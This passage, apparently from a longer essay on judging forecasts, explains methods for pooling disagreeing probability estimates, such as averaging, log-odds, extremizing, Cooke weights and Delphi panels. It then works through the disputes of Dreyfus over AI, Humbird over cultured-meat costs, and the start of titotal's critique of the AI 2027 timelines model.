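Pooling judgements too early preserves mistakes. Suppose the critic's 20% rests partly on his belief that the pilot line's accounts leave out failed cells. An audit then shows that they don't, and he raises his figure to 50%. Averaging the original 70% and 20% gives 45%, but averaging 70% and 50% gives 60%. The 45% gives half weight to an estimate based partly on a mistaken objection.

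Pooling can also double-count an argument. A listener who has already lowered the forecast because of the critic's objection shouldn't average in the critic's 20% as well, unless the critic has other reasons that the listener can't examine.

It is therefore best to settle whatever can be checked, ask both people for a new figure and pool only the disagreement that remains.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

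The simplest method is to average the probabilities. With equal weights, 70% and 20% give 45%.

The main alternative is to average the log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds. For two people with equal weights, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root:

√(7/3 × 1/4) = √(7/12) = 0.76, which is a probability of about 43%

The two methods give similar results here, but very different ones when someone gives an extreme figure. If the critic says 0.1% instead of 20%, averaging the probabilities gives 35% and averaging the log-odds gives less than 5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as a strength of log-odds averaging, because it gives real weight to an expert's judgement that something is very unlikely. That is a strength only if the expert has good reason for the figure. A critic who carelessly says 0% would reduce the log-odds average to zero,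 whatever anyone else thought.

Each method is exactly right in some situations. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging probabilities is correct when only one of two cases applies and nobody knows which. This is why the earlier calculation averaged 25% and 70% for an objection that might or might not be sound. Averaging log-odds is correct when both people report the same evidence. It is also correct when they have separate evidence but both exaggerate it by doubling their log-odds, such as by reporting odds of 16:1 when their evidence justifies 4:1.

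### How much weight a less accurate judge deserves

Equal weights look wrong if one person is usually more accurate. The statisticians Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. For two judges whose errors average out to zero, the weight for the less accurate one is:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the better and worse judges, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The better judge gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The formula applies most directly to quantities such as costs, but it can also serve as a rough guide for log-odds.

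Suppose the forecaster estimates that a cell will cost $100, the critic estimates $120, and his typical error is twice hers.

| Correlation of their errors | Critic's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $104 |
| 0.5 | 0% | $100 |
| 0.8 | −33% | $93 |

When the forecaster's and critic's errors are unrelated, the critic's estimate deserves some weight because his mistakes will sometimes cancel hers. At a correlation of 0.5, he makes all of her mistakes and others of his own, so his estimate adds no information to hers.

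At a correlation of 0.8, the critic's estimate gets a negative weight because he tends to make the forecaster's mistakes in an exaggerated form. Suppose both rely on a supplier's price list that may be too high or too low, and the forecaster partly corrects for this while the critic trusts the list completely. If his estimate is above hers, the list was probably too high, so her estimate is probably still a little high. The listener should therefore adjust the forecaster's estimate down, away from the critic's, to $93.

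In general, the less accurate judge should get positive weight only if the correlation between the two judges' errors is smaller than σ₁/σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the more and less accurate judges' errors. The correlation can easily exceed that limit when both have read the same reports. The best weight is then negative, but a listener rarely knows the correlation well enough to justify a negative weight, so zero is usually safer.

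### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, weights calculated from past errors often do worse than equal weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the poor record of Bates and Granger's weights as part of a long-standing "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple combinations keep beating sophisticated ones.

Much of the explanation is that the best weight is itself uncertain. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), this uncertainty adds the following amount to the variance (the average squared error) of the combined forecast:

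variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

Equal weights have no estimation error, but they differ from the best weights by a fixed amount. An estimated weight is better than an equal one only if its typical error is smaller than that amount. If the critic's typical error is only 20% larger than the forecaster's and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the critic's forecast is 41%. An estimate of that weight is worth using only if it is accurate to within about nine percentage points, which takes roughly 30 past forecasts from each person. Few technological forecasters have made 30 comparable forecasts whose outcomes are known.

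Unequal weights become worthwhile when the difference in accuracy is large and well established. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) notes that, in theory, some set of unequal weights always does better when independent forecasters differ in accuracy. But *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes one study's conclusion that there is "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weights. Suppose the original forecast is 70% and the critic's is 20%. If the critic is clearly half as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, he should get a weight of 20%, which gives a pooled forecast of 60%. If the listener merely suspects that he is somewhat less accurate, the equal-weight forecast of 45% is as good as any other.

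### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting the judgements of experts who have no useful track record. An analyst gives the experts test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers.

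Cooke's method scores experts on calibration and on how narrow their ranges are, since anyone can be right with a range from zero to infinity. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight. The analyst then averages the experts' answers to the real question using these weights.

Researchers disagree about how well performance-based weights work. In 2008 Robert Clemen objected that much of the supporting evidence came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. He recalculated the weights with one question left out at a time, used them to predict the missing answer and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting the missing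 answer, when it should be low.

Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test in 2017. In each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and used them to predict the rest. Cooke's weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 studies because they produced much narrower ranges, although equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions. A company that wants a precise estimate therefore has some reason to prefer Cooke's weights, but may not if it mainly fears overconfidence.

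### When agreement should raise confidence

The average of two probabilities always lies between them, but the right answer is sometimes higher or lower than both. Suppose two engineers start from even odds, study different evidence about the battery and both reach 70%. Each set of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49:9, or about 84%. If both engineers had read the same report, its evidence would count only once, and the answer would be 70%.

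Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a rule that works this way. In the rule's simplest form, people who learn someone else's probability multiply their own odds by that person's. The resulting probability can be higher than anyone's original one, an effect they call "synergy". They admit that synergy may look like a flaw but argue that rules without it are flawed, because those rules don't account for the way two opinions can support each other.

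The rule also gives the same result whatever order the opinions arrive in, unlike repeated averaging. Someone at 70% who averages with a person at 20% and then with a person at 60% ends up at 52.5%, but would end up at 42.5% if the order were reversed.

The multiplication goes wrong if people didn't start from even odds. Two people who both say that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six would end up with odds of 1:25, although neither has any evidence about the throw. Tammet and colleagues give the correction, which is to divide out the starting odds so that they count only once:

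combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) ÷ starting odds

For the die, this gives 1:5 again. For the battery, it gives a surprising answer. If the forecaster and the critic both started from the 25% base rate and looked at separate evidence, her 70% and his 20% combine to:

(7/3 × 1/4) ÷ (1/3) = 7/4, or 64%

The result is well above the average of 45% because the critic's 20% is only slightly below the base rate. He has found weak evidence against the battery, with a likelihood ratio of 3/4, while she has found stronger evidence for it, with a ratio of 7. The second bus company should prepare for the battery if the battery's chance is above 50%, so it would wrongly do nothing if it relied on the average.

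This calculation is valid only if the critic formed his view without her evidence. If he has studied her cost data and still says 20%, he thinks the data are weak evidence, and multiplying would give them full weight despite his objection.

Tammet and colleagues also measured how much using the wrong method slows the growth of a bettor's money. They simulated 100,000 bets in each of several situations and compared the growth with the best possible growth. The table shows the shortfall per bet in bits, where a total shortfall of one bit means ending with half as much money as the best possible growth would give. The simulated bettors started from even odds when their evidence was separate.

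| How the two figures arise | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| The evidence is separate | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| The evidence is separate, but both people double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A shortfall of 0.089 leaves the bettor with about 54% of the best possible sum after ten bets. Across these three situations, averaging log-odds has the smallest worst-case loss, so it is a reasonable default for a listener who doesn't know where the figures came from. The simulations can't show how common each situation is in real disputes.

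### Extremizing in practice

With many forecasters, nobody can work out exactly how much of their evidence overlaps. Researchers instead average the forecasts and push the result towards 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. The usual formula raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = (average odds)ᵃ

If a is 1, the average doesn't change. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, which is the right answer for two people who started at 50% and have separate evidence.

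*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why large groups need this correction. One reason is that probabilities can't go above 100%. If the best estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 percentage points but too low by as much as 90, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The other reason is that sensible forecasters keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. The group is missing less, so it can justify more confidence than its members express.

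They tested this on forecasts by nearly 2,000 people about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Forecasters rated their own expertise on each question. For the more expert half, the best value of a was 2.43, which turns an average of 70% into 89%. Using that value improved the group's Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert half, the best value was 3.08, and the score improved from 0.196 to 0.139.

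The less expert half was therefore less accurate before the correction but more accurate after it. That fits the theory, since people who know less should make less extreme judgements and so need a larger correction. But Baron and colleagues fitted each value of a to the same questions they used to measure the improvement. The values barely changed when they left out single questions, so no single surprising event produced the result, but other kinds of questions may need a different correction. In later research, they found cases where the best value was below 1 because the original judgements were much too extreme.

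*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also used a one-parameter formula, which did better than several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The online essay *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* accepts that extremizing has performed well but warns that the analyst's freedom to choose the parameter can make a method look better on old data than it will be on new questions.

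A listener with only two opinions to combine should be much more careful than these experiments might suggest. The power of 3.08 suited a crowd with many separate pieces of information. For two well-calibrated people with no evidence in common, a power of 2 at most is justified, and people who have debated each other in public share a lot of evidence.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that extremizing should move a forecast away from the starting probability, which isn't always towards the nearer end of the scale. Suppose two people start from the 25% base rate and separately reach 40%. Squaring the odds of their shared forecast lowers it to 31%, although both people found evidence in its favour. Extremizing away from 25% raises it to 57%.

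### Bias, information and noise

Whether to average or extremize depends on why people disagree. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divide forecasting error into three parts and explain them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice. Forecasters estimate the probability of two heads, which is 25% if they know nothing else.

Three forecasters estimate the chance that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. The first learns the result of the first toss, so she says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts vary because she has information. The second wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so he always says 36%, which is bias. The third mistakes the result of an unrelated coin toss for that of the first toss. His forecasts vary as much as the first forecaster's, but this variation is noise because it is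 unrelated to the outcome.

Averaging removes noise because random errors cancel. It can't remove a bias that everyone shares, and it dilutes information that only one person has. In the coin game, averaging the informed forecaster's estimate with the confused forecaster's gives a worse forecast than the informed one alone.

The model showed that noise mattered more than researchers had expected. In the same large tournaments, organizers had trained forecasters in probability, put them in teams and grouped the best ones together. All three measures improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the organizers had designed the training to reduce bias.

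In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) then applied the model to pooling methods. Thirty days before the outcome, averaging the probabilities of untrained people reduced noise, which improved their Brier score by about 0.07, but it also pulled forecasts towards 50% and diluted private information, which cancelled about 0.02 of that gain. A method very similar to averaging log-odds avoided nearly all of the pull towards 50%.

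They also tested a more complicated method that assumes some of the disagreement comes from private information and extremizes accordingly. It was the most accurate statistical method overall, but did worse than the log-odds-like average when nearly everyone in the group had worked on the same team. People who have discussed a question have shared most of what they know, so their remaining disagreement is almost entirely noise.

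This is a good argument for plain averaging after a long exchange between a forecaster and a critic, but the evidence comes from political questions that closed within six months. Two people who disagree about a battery ten years away may differ because one is systematically optimistic about new technology, and averaging only halves that bias.

### Correcting for shared information

Combining estimates can be a problem when everyone has relied on the same source. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll address this by asking each person for their own estimate and for their prediction of the others' average estimate. People's guesses about others' estimates depend heavily on what everyone knows, so comparing the two answers helps to separate shared information from private information.

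Suppose many engineers have read a published test suggesting that a battery will last 500 charges. Each has also run a private test, and these tests average 800 charges, which is the true figure. If the engineers give equal weight to the published test and their own, their estimates average 650. The published test has pulled the average down, and surveying more engineers won't correct this.

When asked about the others, each engineer again combines the published 500 with a best guess about the private tests, which is the engineer's own estimate. These answers average (500 + 650) ÷ 2 = 575. The group's estimate is 75 above what its members expect it to be, which shows that the private evidence points higher. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds this difference to the average:

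650 + (650 − 575) = 725

The minimal pivot removes half of the error here. To make the full correction, which would give 800, the analyst would need to know how much weight the engineers gave to the published test.

In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley reports one controlled experiment and two with real-world forecasts. Overall, the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the simple average. When people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads, the pivot helped most if the true rate was near 50% and less if it was near 0% or 100%. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes a larger correction, which removes more of the shared error but also magnifies any mistakes people make in guessing what others think.

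Pivoting needs a group, so it can't combine the judgements of one forecaster and one critic. It is more useful when each side has a dozen supporters who have all read the same few papers.

### What structured discussion adds

Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, note that groups whose members share information before judging have mostly shown no dramatic advantage in accuracy. Discussion ought to beat any formula, because people can exchange evidence as well as numbers, but one reason for the weaker results is that people tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member has different facts and the group can find the best answer only by combining them. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, describe the neglect of such private facts as a well-documented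 bias in small groups, and consider whether online crowds share it.

Discussion can also spread errors. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants saw each other's answers and could revise their own. Many were confidently wrong at the start, and social influence made this worse. Those who at first admitted they were unsure learned more than those who had been confidently wrong.

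The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is designed to let people exchange evidence without social pressure. Panel members give estimates anonymously, often with reasons. An organizer sends everyone a summary, the members revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a few rounds. The final answer is usually the median or average of the last round. Because the estimates are anonymous, members can abandon a bad one more easily, and a famous member is less able to dominate.

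In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. The panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods. Panels also tend to converge whether or not they are right, so their agreement doesn't count as several independent opinions.

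An adversarial collaboration is more like a dispute between a forecaster and a critic. People who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organized one on the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven people who were worried about this and 11 sceptics spent weeks reading and answering each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

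Both groups moved slightly towards each other. Hearing the rebuttals led the worried group to lower its odds by a quarter and the sceptics to raise theirs by a fifth. To close the gap, one group would have had to change its odds by a factor of more than 300. Nearly all of a disagreement can therefore remain after weeks of careful argument, even if each side has heard the other's case.

The combined estimate can also depend heavily on how the final figures are averaged. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. How far the sceptics' figure falls below 1% barely affects the simple average but strongly affects the log-odds average, which therefore relies on the sceptics being able to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance. Someone who doubts that anybody can do this for events decades away has a good reason to prefer a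 figure nearer 10%.

### Choosing a method

How a listener should combine two people's judgements depends on what each person knows and how well they judge it. If one has all of the other's information and judges it at least as well, the listener should use that person's judgement alone. If they have the same evidence and are about equally accurate, the listener should average their log-odds. If their evidence is separate and they started from the same base rate, the listener should multiply their likelihood ratios.

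Most disputes fall between the last two cases. The listener can then average the log-odds and push the result away from the base rate:

new odds = base-rate odds × rᵏ

Here r is the square root of the product of the two people's likelihood ratios. For the battery, r is √(7 × 3/4), or about 2.3. The power k is 1 if the two people have the same evidence and 2 if their evidence has no overlap. If roughly half of it overlaps, 1.5 is a reasonable k.

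Weights should stay equal unless a long record or a good set of test questions shows a clear difference in accuracy. The table gives the results for a forecaster who estimates 70% and a critic who estimates 20%, with a base rate of 25%.

| What the listener knows about the two people | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One has all of the other's information and judges at least as well | Use that person's figure | 70% or 20% |
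| They disagree about a single point, and one of them must be right | Average the probabilities, weighted by each person's chance of being right | 45% at even chances |
| The forecaster is clearly twice as accurate, and their errors are unrelated | Give the critic a weight of 20% | 60% |
| They have the same evidence and similar accuracy | Average the log-odds | 43% |
| About half of their evidence overlaps | Push the log-odds average away from the base rate, with k = 1.5 | 54% |
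| Their evidence is entirely separate | Multiply the likelihood ratios | 64% |
| None of the above | Average the log-odds | 43% |

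## Three disputes worked from start to finish

The new battery was a made-up example, so all the numbers needed to weigh a rebuttal were available. In a real dispute, the reader has to estimate the base rate and the likelihood ratios. Every credence and likelihood ratio in the following three disputes is an illustrative estimate, and another careful reader could reasonably choose different figures.

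Three examples can't show that the method makes people more accurate. These disputes are unusual in that each critic had a serious case and left a detailed written record. Knowing how an old dispute turned out also makes it easier to pick sensible numbers for it.

### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

In 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they expected a significant advance on at least one hard problem, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, because the four researchers had long experience of turning complicated problems into working models and machines.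 Its main fault was that it did not mention the possibility that some of the problems were much harder than others. One of the four had designed the IBM 701, which had less than 74,000 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI), predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A few years later the RAND Corporation, a research organization, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Simon ran there with Allen Newell. Dreyfus got the job through his brother, a computer specialist at RAND (Brey, 2001). In the report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), Dreyfus compared the researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver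 from dirt and expected gold to follow.

Dreyfus attacked two forecasts. One was Simon's, whose deadline was two years away. The other was the field's general expectation that digital computers would eventually match people at everyday tasks such as using language.

Dreyfus had evidence against Simon's forecast. The chess program Simon had helped write hadn't improved in five years, and it had lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Progress on theorems was no better. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300.

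Suppose a reader in 1965 trusted Simon enough to give the chess forecast a 30% chance. A program that still loses to beginners two years before the deadline might be 30 times as likely if the forecast is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. The odds then drop from 3:7 to 1:70, a probability of about 1.4%, which is low enough to reject the forecast for almost any purpose. Dreyfus's lack of standing hardly matters here, because anyone can understand that the program lost.

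Researchers disputed his version of events. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply by the AI researcher Seymour Papert, has a chapter headed "Liars?" that includes a section on whether Simon had hidden the unexpected difficulties. A reader could ignore that quarrel, because Simon's honesty doesn't affect how well the program played.

The general expectation was harder to judge. Researchers treated their early successes as evidence for it, and Dreyfus offered an undercutting defeater. He argued that programs for game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded on the easy parts and then stalled. In translation, mechanical dictionaries worked by 1954, but five government agencies then spent about $16 million and learned mainly how complicated language is. If the easy parts come first in every field, early success is nearly as likely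 when the hard parts are impossible as when they aren't, so it is weak evidence that the hard parts can be done.

Suppose the reader had thought it 80% likely that digital computers would be able to translate ordinary prose well 60 years later, but would have said 60% without the early successes. If the rebuttal completely undercuts those successes as evidence, the estimate returns to 60%.

Dreyfus also made a forecast of his own. He called the translation of natural language "totally intractable" for digital computers, suggested that they were near their limit, and thought that only machines of a different kind would get past it. His best evidence was an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and then we read, "The box was in the pen." People know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes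 and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that nobody could give a machine all the facts of this sort that people know. Dreyfus added that even if someone could, the list would be too long to search fast enough. In his view, people manage by responding to clues they don't examine one by one and by leaving words as vague as the situation allows, whereas a digital computer needs everything made definite.

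If this argument were sound, it would rule out every digital approach, but a reader could find two gaps in it from the paper alone. First, Dreyfus agreed with Bar-Hillel that a translating machine would have to learn about the world, then dismissed learning because he thought it already requires the human abilities in question. Yet he also mentioned a program that had begun to invent its own tests for recognizing letters, though it had managed only five. Second, he described a program that recognized patterns by combining probabilities. A digital computer can therefore give "pen" a 90% chance of meaning "playpen" and a 10% chance of meaning "writing pen" and carry on, so being built from definite parts doesn't prevent it from handling vague words.

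Armstrong and colleagues class Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no specific expertise in AI, and they think people in 1965 had reason to find his analysis implausible. But he knew the field's publications well, and many of his claims about human thinking were testable. On translation, he was largely passing on the views of insiders. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". People seldom say that about their own life's work without good reason, so his opinion deserved more weight than Dreyfus's or Simon's. But Oettinger's expertise covered only the methods people had tried, and nobody was an expert on every program a digital computer might ever run.

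A reader might therefore have given the argument for a fixed limit a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound, good translation within 60 years has perhaps a 5% chance, and if it isn't, the chance stays at 60%:

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60% = 49%

Dreyfus's paper should therefore have lowered the probability of the chess forecast to almost zero and that of the translation forecast from 80% to about 49%. A government would still have had good reason to continue some research on translation.

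Simon's deadline passed without a computer becoming chess champion. Digital computers later beat every human chess player, and Armstrong and colleagues note that by 2014 these computers could translate most passages at least understandably. In the course slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judges that neural networks outperform people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. That exception weakened in 2025, when an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

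The language models of 2025 and 2026 run on digital computers, and they translate ordinary prose and attempt riddles, another activity that Dreyfus placed beyond such computers. They still make mistakes, but if you give one Bar-Hillel's story, it will normally interpret the pen as a playpen. The models learned about boxes and pens from enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write the list of facts that Bar-Hillel thought impossible.

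Dreyfus was right, and for good reasons, that search and hand-written rules would not be enough. He had quoted Shannon's wish for a computer that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities, which is a fair description of a neural network. But he wrongly thought this required a different kind of machine, when a new kind of program was enough. He said later that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible, but he wrote in the 1965 paper that in the long run we must think of "non-digital automata".

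A hasty reader in 1965 could have dismissed the paper because a philosopher was mocking engineers, and gone on expecting a computer chess champion by 1967. Another could have waited until 1967, seen that Dreyfus was right about chess, and concluded that he must also be right about the limit on what computers could ever do, even though the chess question covered only two years.

### Humbird and the price of cultured meat

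Companies make cultured meat by growing animal cells in tanks instead of in animals. In March 2018, Memphis Meats aimed to be in expensive restaurants by 2019 and to cut its costs to $3 to $4 a pound by 2021. Mark Post, a leading researcher in the field, had predicted in 2017 that small amounts would be on sale in three or four years, and that prices acceptable to the wider public would take another three or four. In 2021 the consultancy CE Delft argued that the large cost reductions needed for a big industry by 2030 were feasible, according to *Cultured meat*, a comparison of cost studies by the research organization Rethink Priorities.

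Suppose that in January 2022 a reader had to judge the forecast that a commercial plant would produce cultured meat cells for $25 a kilogram or less by the end of 2030. The reader had followed the companies' announcements and gave the forecast a 50% chance.

The companies' forecasting record was already bad. Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, collected 273 public predictions, mostly from companies and a few researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions about cultured meat being on the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 all expected more cultured meat on sale than there was. Three of the first nine correct predictions were right only on a literal reading, because they said a product was "at least" some number of years away.

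The first sale took place in December 2020, when a private members' club in Singapore served nuggets made of about 70% cultured chicken. The company sold them at a loss. By the following October, the club had stopped serving them in its restaurant, citing production delays. Dullaghan's organization asked two volunteers to buy some, but neither could.

Dullaghan warns that the predictions aren't a representative sample. In a comment that a reader reposted under the article, the futurist Anders Sandberg suggested that pessimists may not make predictions, and that the optimists had misjudged the speed of progress but perhaps not the eventual outcome. Even so, a firm that needs investors has a reason to promise a product within a few years whatever its prospects. Its promise then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the reader should return to the probability they would have given without it,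 say 20%. The fall from 50% to 20% comes from the companies' incentives and record, without any technical evidence.

David Humbird, a process-engineering consultant, analyzed the economics of producing cultured meat at scale. Open Philanthropy paid for the analysis. It had also given grants to promote cultured meat, so there is little reason to suspect that it wanted bad news. Humbird delivered his full report, *Scale-Up Economics for Cultured Meat* (Humbird, 2020), at the end of 2020, and a journal published a shorter version, *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021), the next summer.

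His argument concerns growing a large mass of cells, a step that nuggets and steaks share. Companies hoped to do this in large steel tanks, as breweries and drug makers do with microbes. But animal cells grow slowly and release ammonia, which stops their growth. They also need oxygen and produce carbon dioxide that the operator has to remove by bubbling gas through the tank. Animal cells have no rigid wall, so bubbling too hard kills them. In tanks larger than about 20 cubic metres, carbon dioxide limits how densely the cells can grow. Breeding more efficient cells won't help, because a cell gives off about as much carbon dioxide as it takes in oxygen.

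Humbird estimated the cost of two kinds of plant. A fed-batch plant adds nutrients to a tank until the batch is finished. A perfusion plant continuously filters out waste, which allows denser growth but only in small tanks.

| Cost per kilogram of cells (rounded) | Fed-batch | Perfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids and other bulk nutrients | $19 | $18 |
| Growth factors (proteins that make cells multiply) | $3 | $3 |
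| Filters, power and labour | $3 | $8 |
| Buildings and equipment | $12 | $23 |
| Total | $37 | $51 |

Humbird set $25 as the limit of affordability because processing, distribution and profit would roughly double it, so shoppers would pay the price of a premium steak for mince. At his assumed scale of 100,000 tonnes a year worldwide, only replacing the purified amino acids with a cheap mixture from soybeans would bring either plant below the limit, cutting the fed-batch cost to $22. Nobody was yet making a mixture that could feed cells on its own, and he called better cells and cheap nutrients "necessary but insufficient" for cultured meat to displace ordinary meat. The fed-batch cost would approach $16 if the world produced about 100 million tonnes a year, because nutrients would then cost almost nothing, but an industry that had barely begun could hardly reach that size by 2030.

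The analysis is an opposing defeater because it gives reasons to expect high costs. It also undercuts the comparison with brewing. Scientists at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, replied with *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis*. They called the analysis thoroughly referenced and useful for finding the obstacles, but disputed many of its assumptions. A reader with no training in biology can still use the table to work out which of their objections matter.

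GFI expected the price of growth factors to drop a thousandfold within about five years. Even if they became free, the fed-batch cost would fall by only $3. GFI also thought Humbird had exaggerated how much a finished plant costs compared with its bare equipment. He used a multiple of 6.6, while the experts GFI consulted favoured 3 to 5. A multiple of 4 would save about $5. Both corrections leave the cost at $29, still above the limit.

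GFI also objected that Humbird relied on data from hamster cells, which drug companies have bred to secrete proteins, not to put on weight. The criticism of his data is fair, but it affects his result less than it seems to, because he had already assumed an improved cell that releases about 94% less ammonia than the ordinary one. GFI cited a patent that reduces ammonia by up to 20% as an example of what companies could do.

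The objection that could change the answer concerns amino acids, the largest cost. GFI pointed to potato protein as another source, and to early data from an animal-feed supplier suggesting that cells grow just as well on food-grade amino acids as on the much purer pharmaceutical kind. Because the supplier hoped to sell to these companies, a careful reader would have wanted an independent test. GFI also mentioned growing cells on edible scaffolds, which might avoid some of the limits on ordinary tanks. Its argument that luxury buyers might pay more than Humbird assumed doesn't bear on this forecast, which is about what the cells cost to make.

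Humbird had the more relevant expertise on the disputed step, and he published a calculation that others could check. The companies had private results he couldn't see, and they might have known that some cells grow much better than hamster cells. But he had already assumed this in their favor, so much of their private evidence could only have confirmed his assumptions.

The forecast now depends on several things going right. Suppose the improved cells have a 50% chance, a suitable cheap nutrient mixture has a 40% chance given those cells, and given both, a company has a 30% chance of financing and running a large sterile plant by 2030. Multiplying these gives 6%. If a different method, such as scaffolds, has a separate 4% chance, the total is about 10%. This figure replaces the 20%. Multiplying the two would count the same technical difficulties twice, because the 20% already reflects earlier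 failures that those difficulties helped cause.

An investor who needed sales within the decade should have abandoned the forecast after reading Humbird's analysis, if they hadn't already done so because of the companies' record. The analysis is much weaker evidence about whether cultured meat will ever be cheap. Rethink Priorities describes his conclusion as applying to production processes similar to known ones, and nobody knows what processes will exist in 2070. A reader who had given cheap cultured meat a 60% chance this century might reasonably have lowered that to 50%.

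Forecasters made a similar judgement soon afterwards. In Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022), a small panel gave a combined 9% chance that annual sales would exceed 50 million tonnes in 2051, though two members had put the chance above 40%. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* reports the criticisms of two independent evaluators, who thought the averaging method and an error in the units had lowered the estimates. They also thought the panel had treated cost studies as predictions, when such studies only work out what would follow from certain assumptions. In their view, developments since 2022 justify a more optimistic but still uncertain outlook.

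A few more countries, including the United States, have since allowed sales. In 2026 cultured meat is still a scarce novelty and hasn't noticeably reduced sales of ordinary meat. That fits a low credence, although the deadline is four years away and the 10% outcome could still happen.

One of Humbird's own calculations puts the cost of cultured meat at $22, so it is hasty to read him as proving it impossible. People who cited the nuggets sold in Singapore as a refutation made the opposite mistake. The nuggets showed that a company could make cultured meat and sell it at a loss, which Humbird never denied.

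### titotal and the AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they argued that it was plausible and included several technical appendices as support. One appendix forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym criticized that appendix at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025).

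One of the appendix's two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasting model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles in 4.5 months. In the model, a superhuman coder arrives some time after the horizon reaches a threshold. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, set that threshold at ten years of human work, and the other set it at a month and a half.

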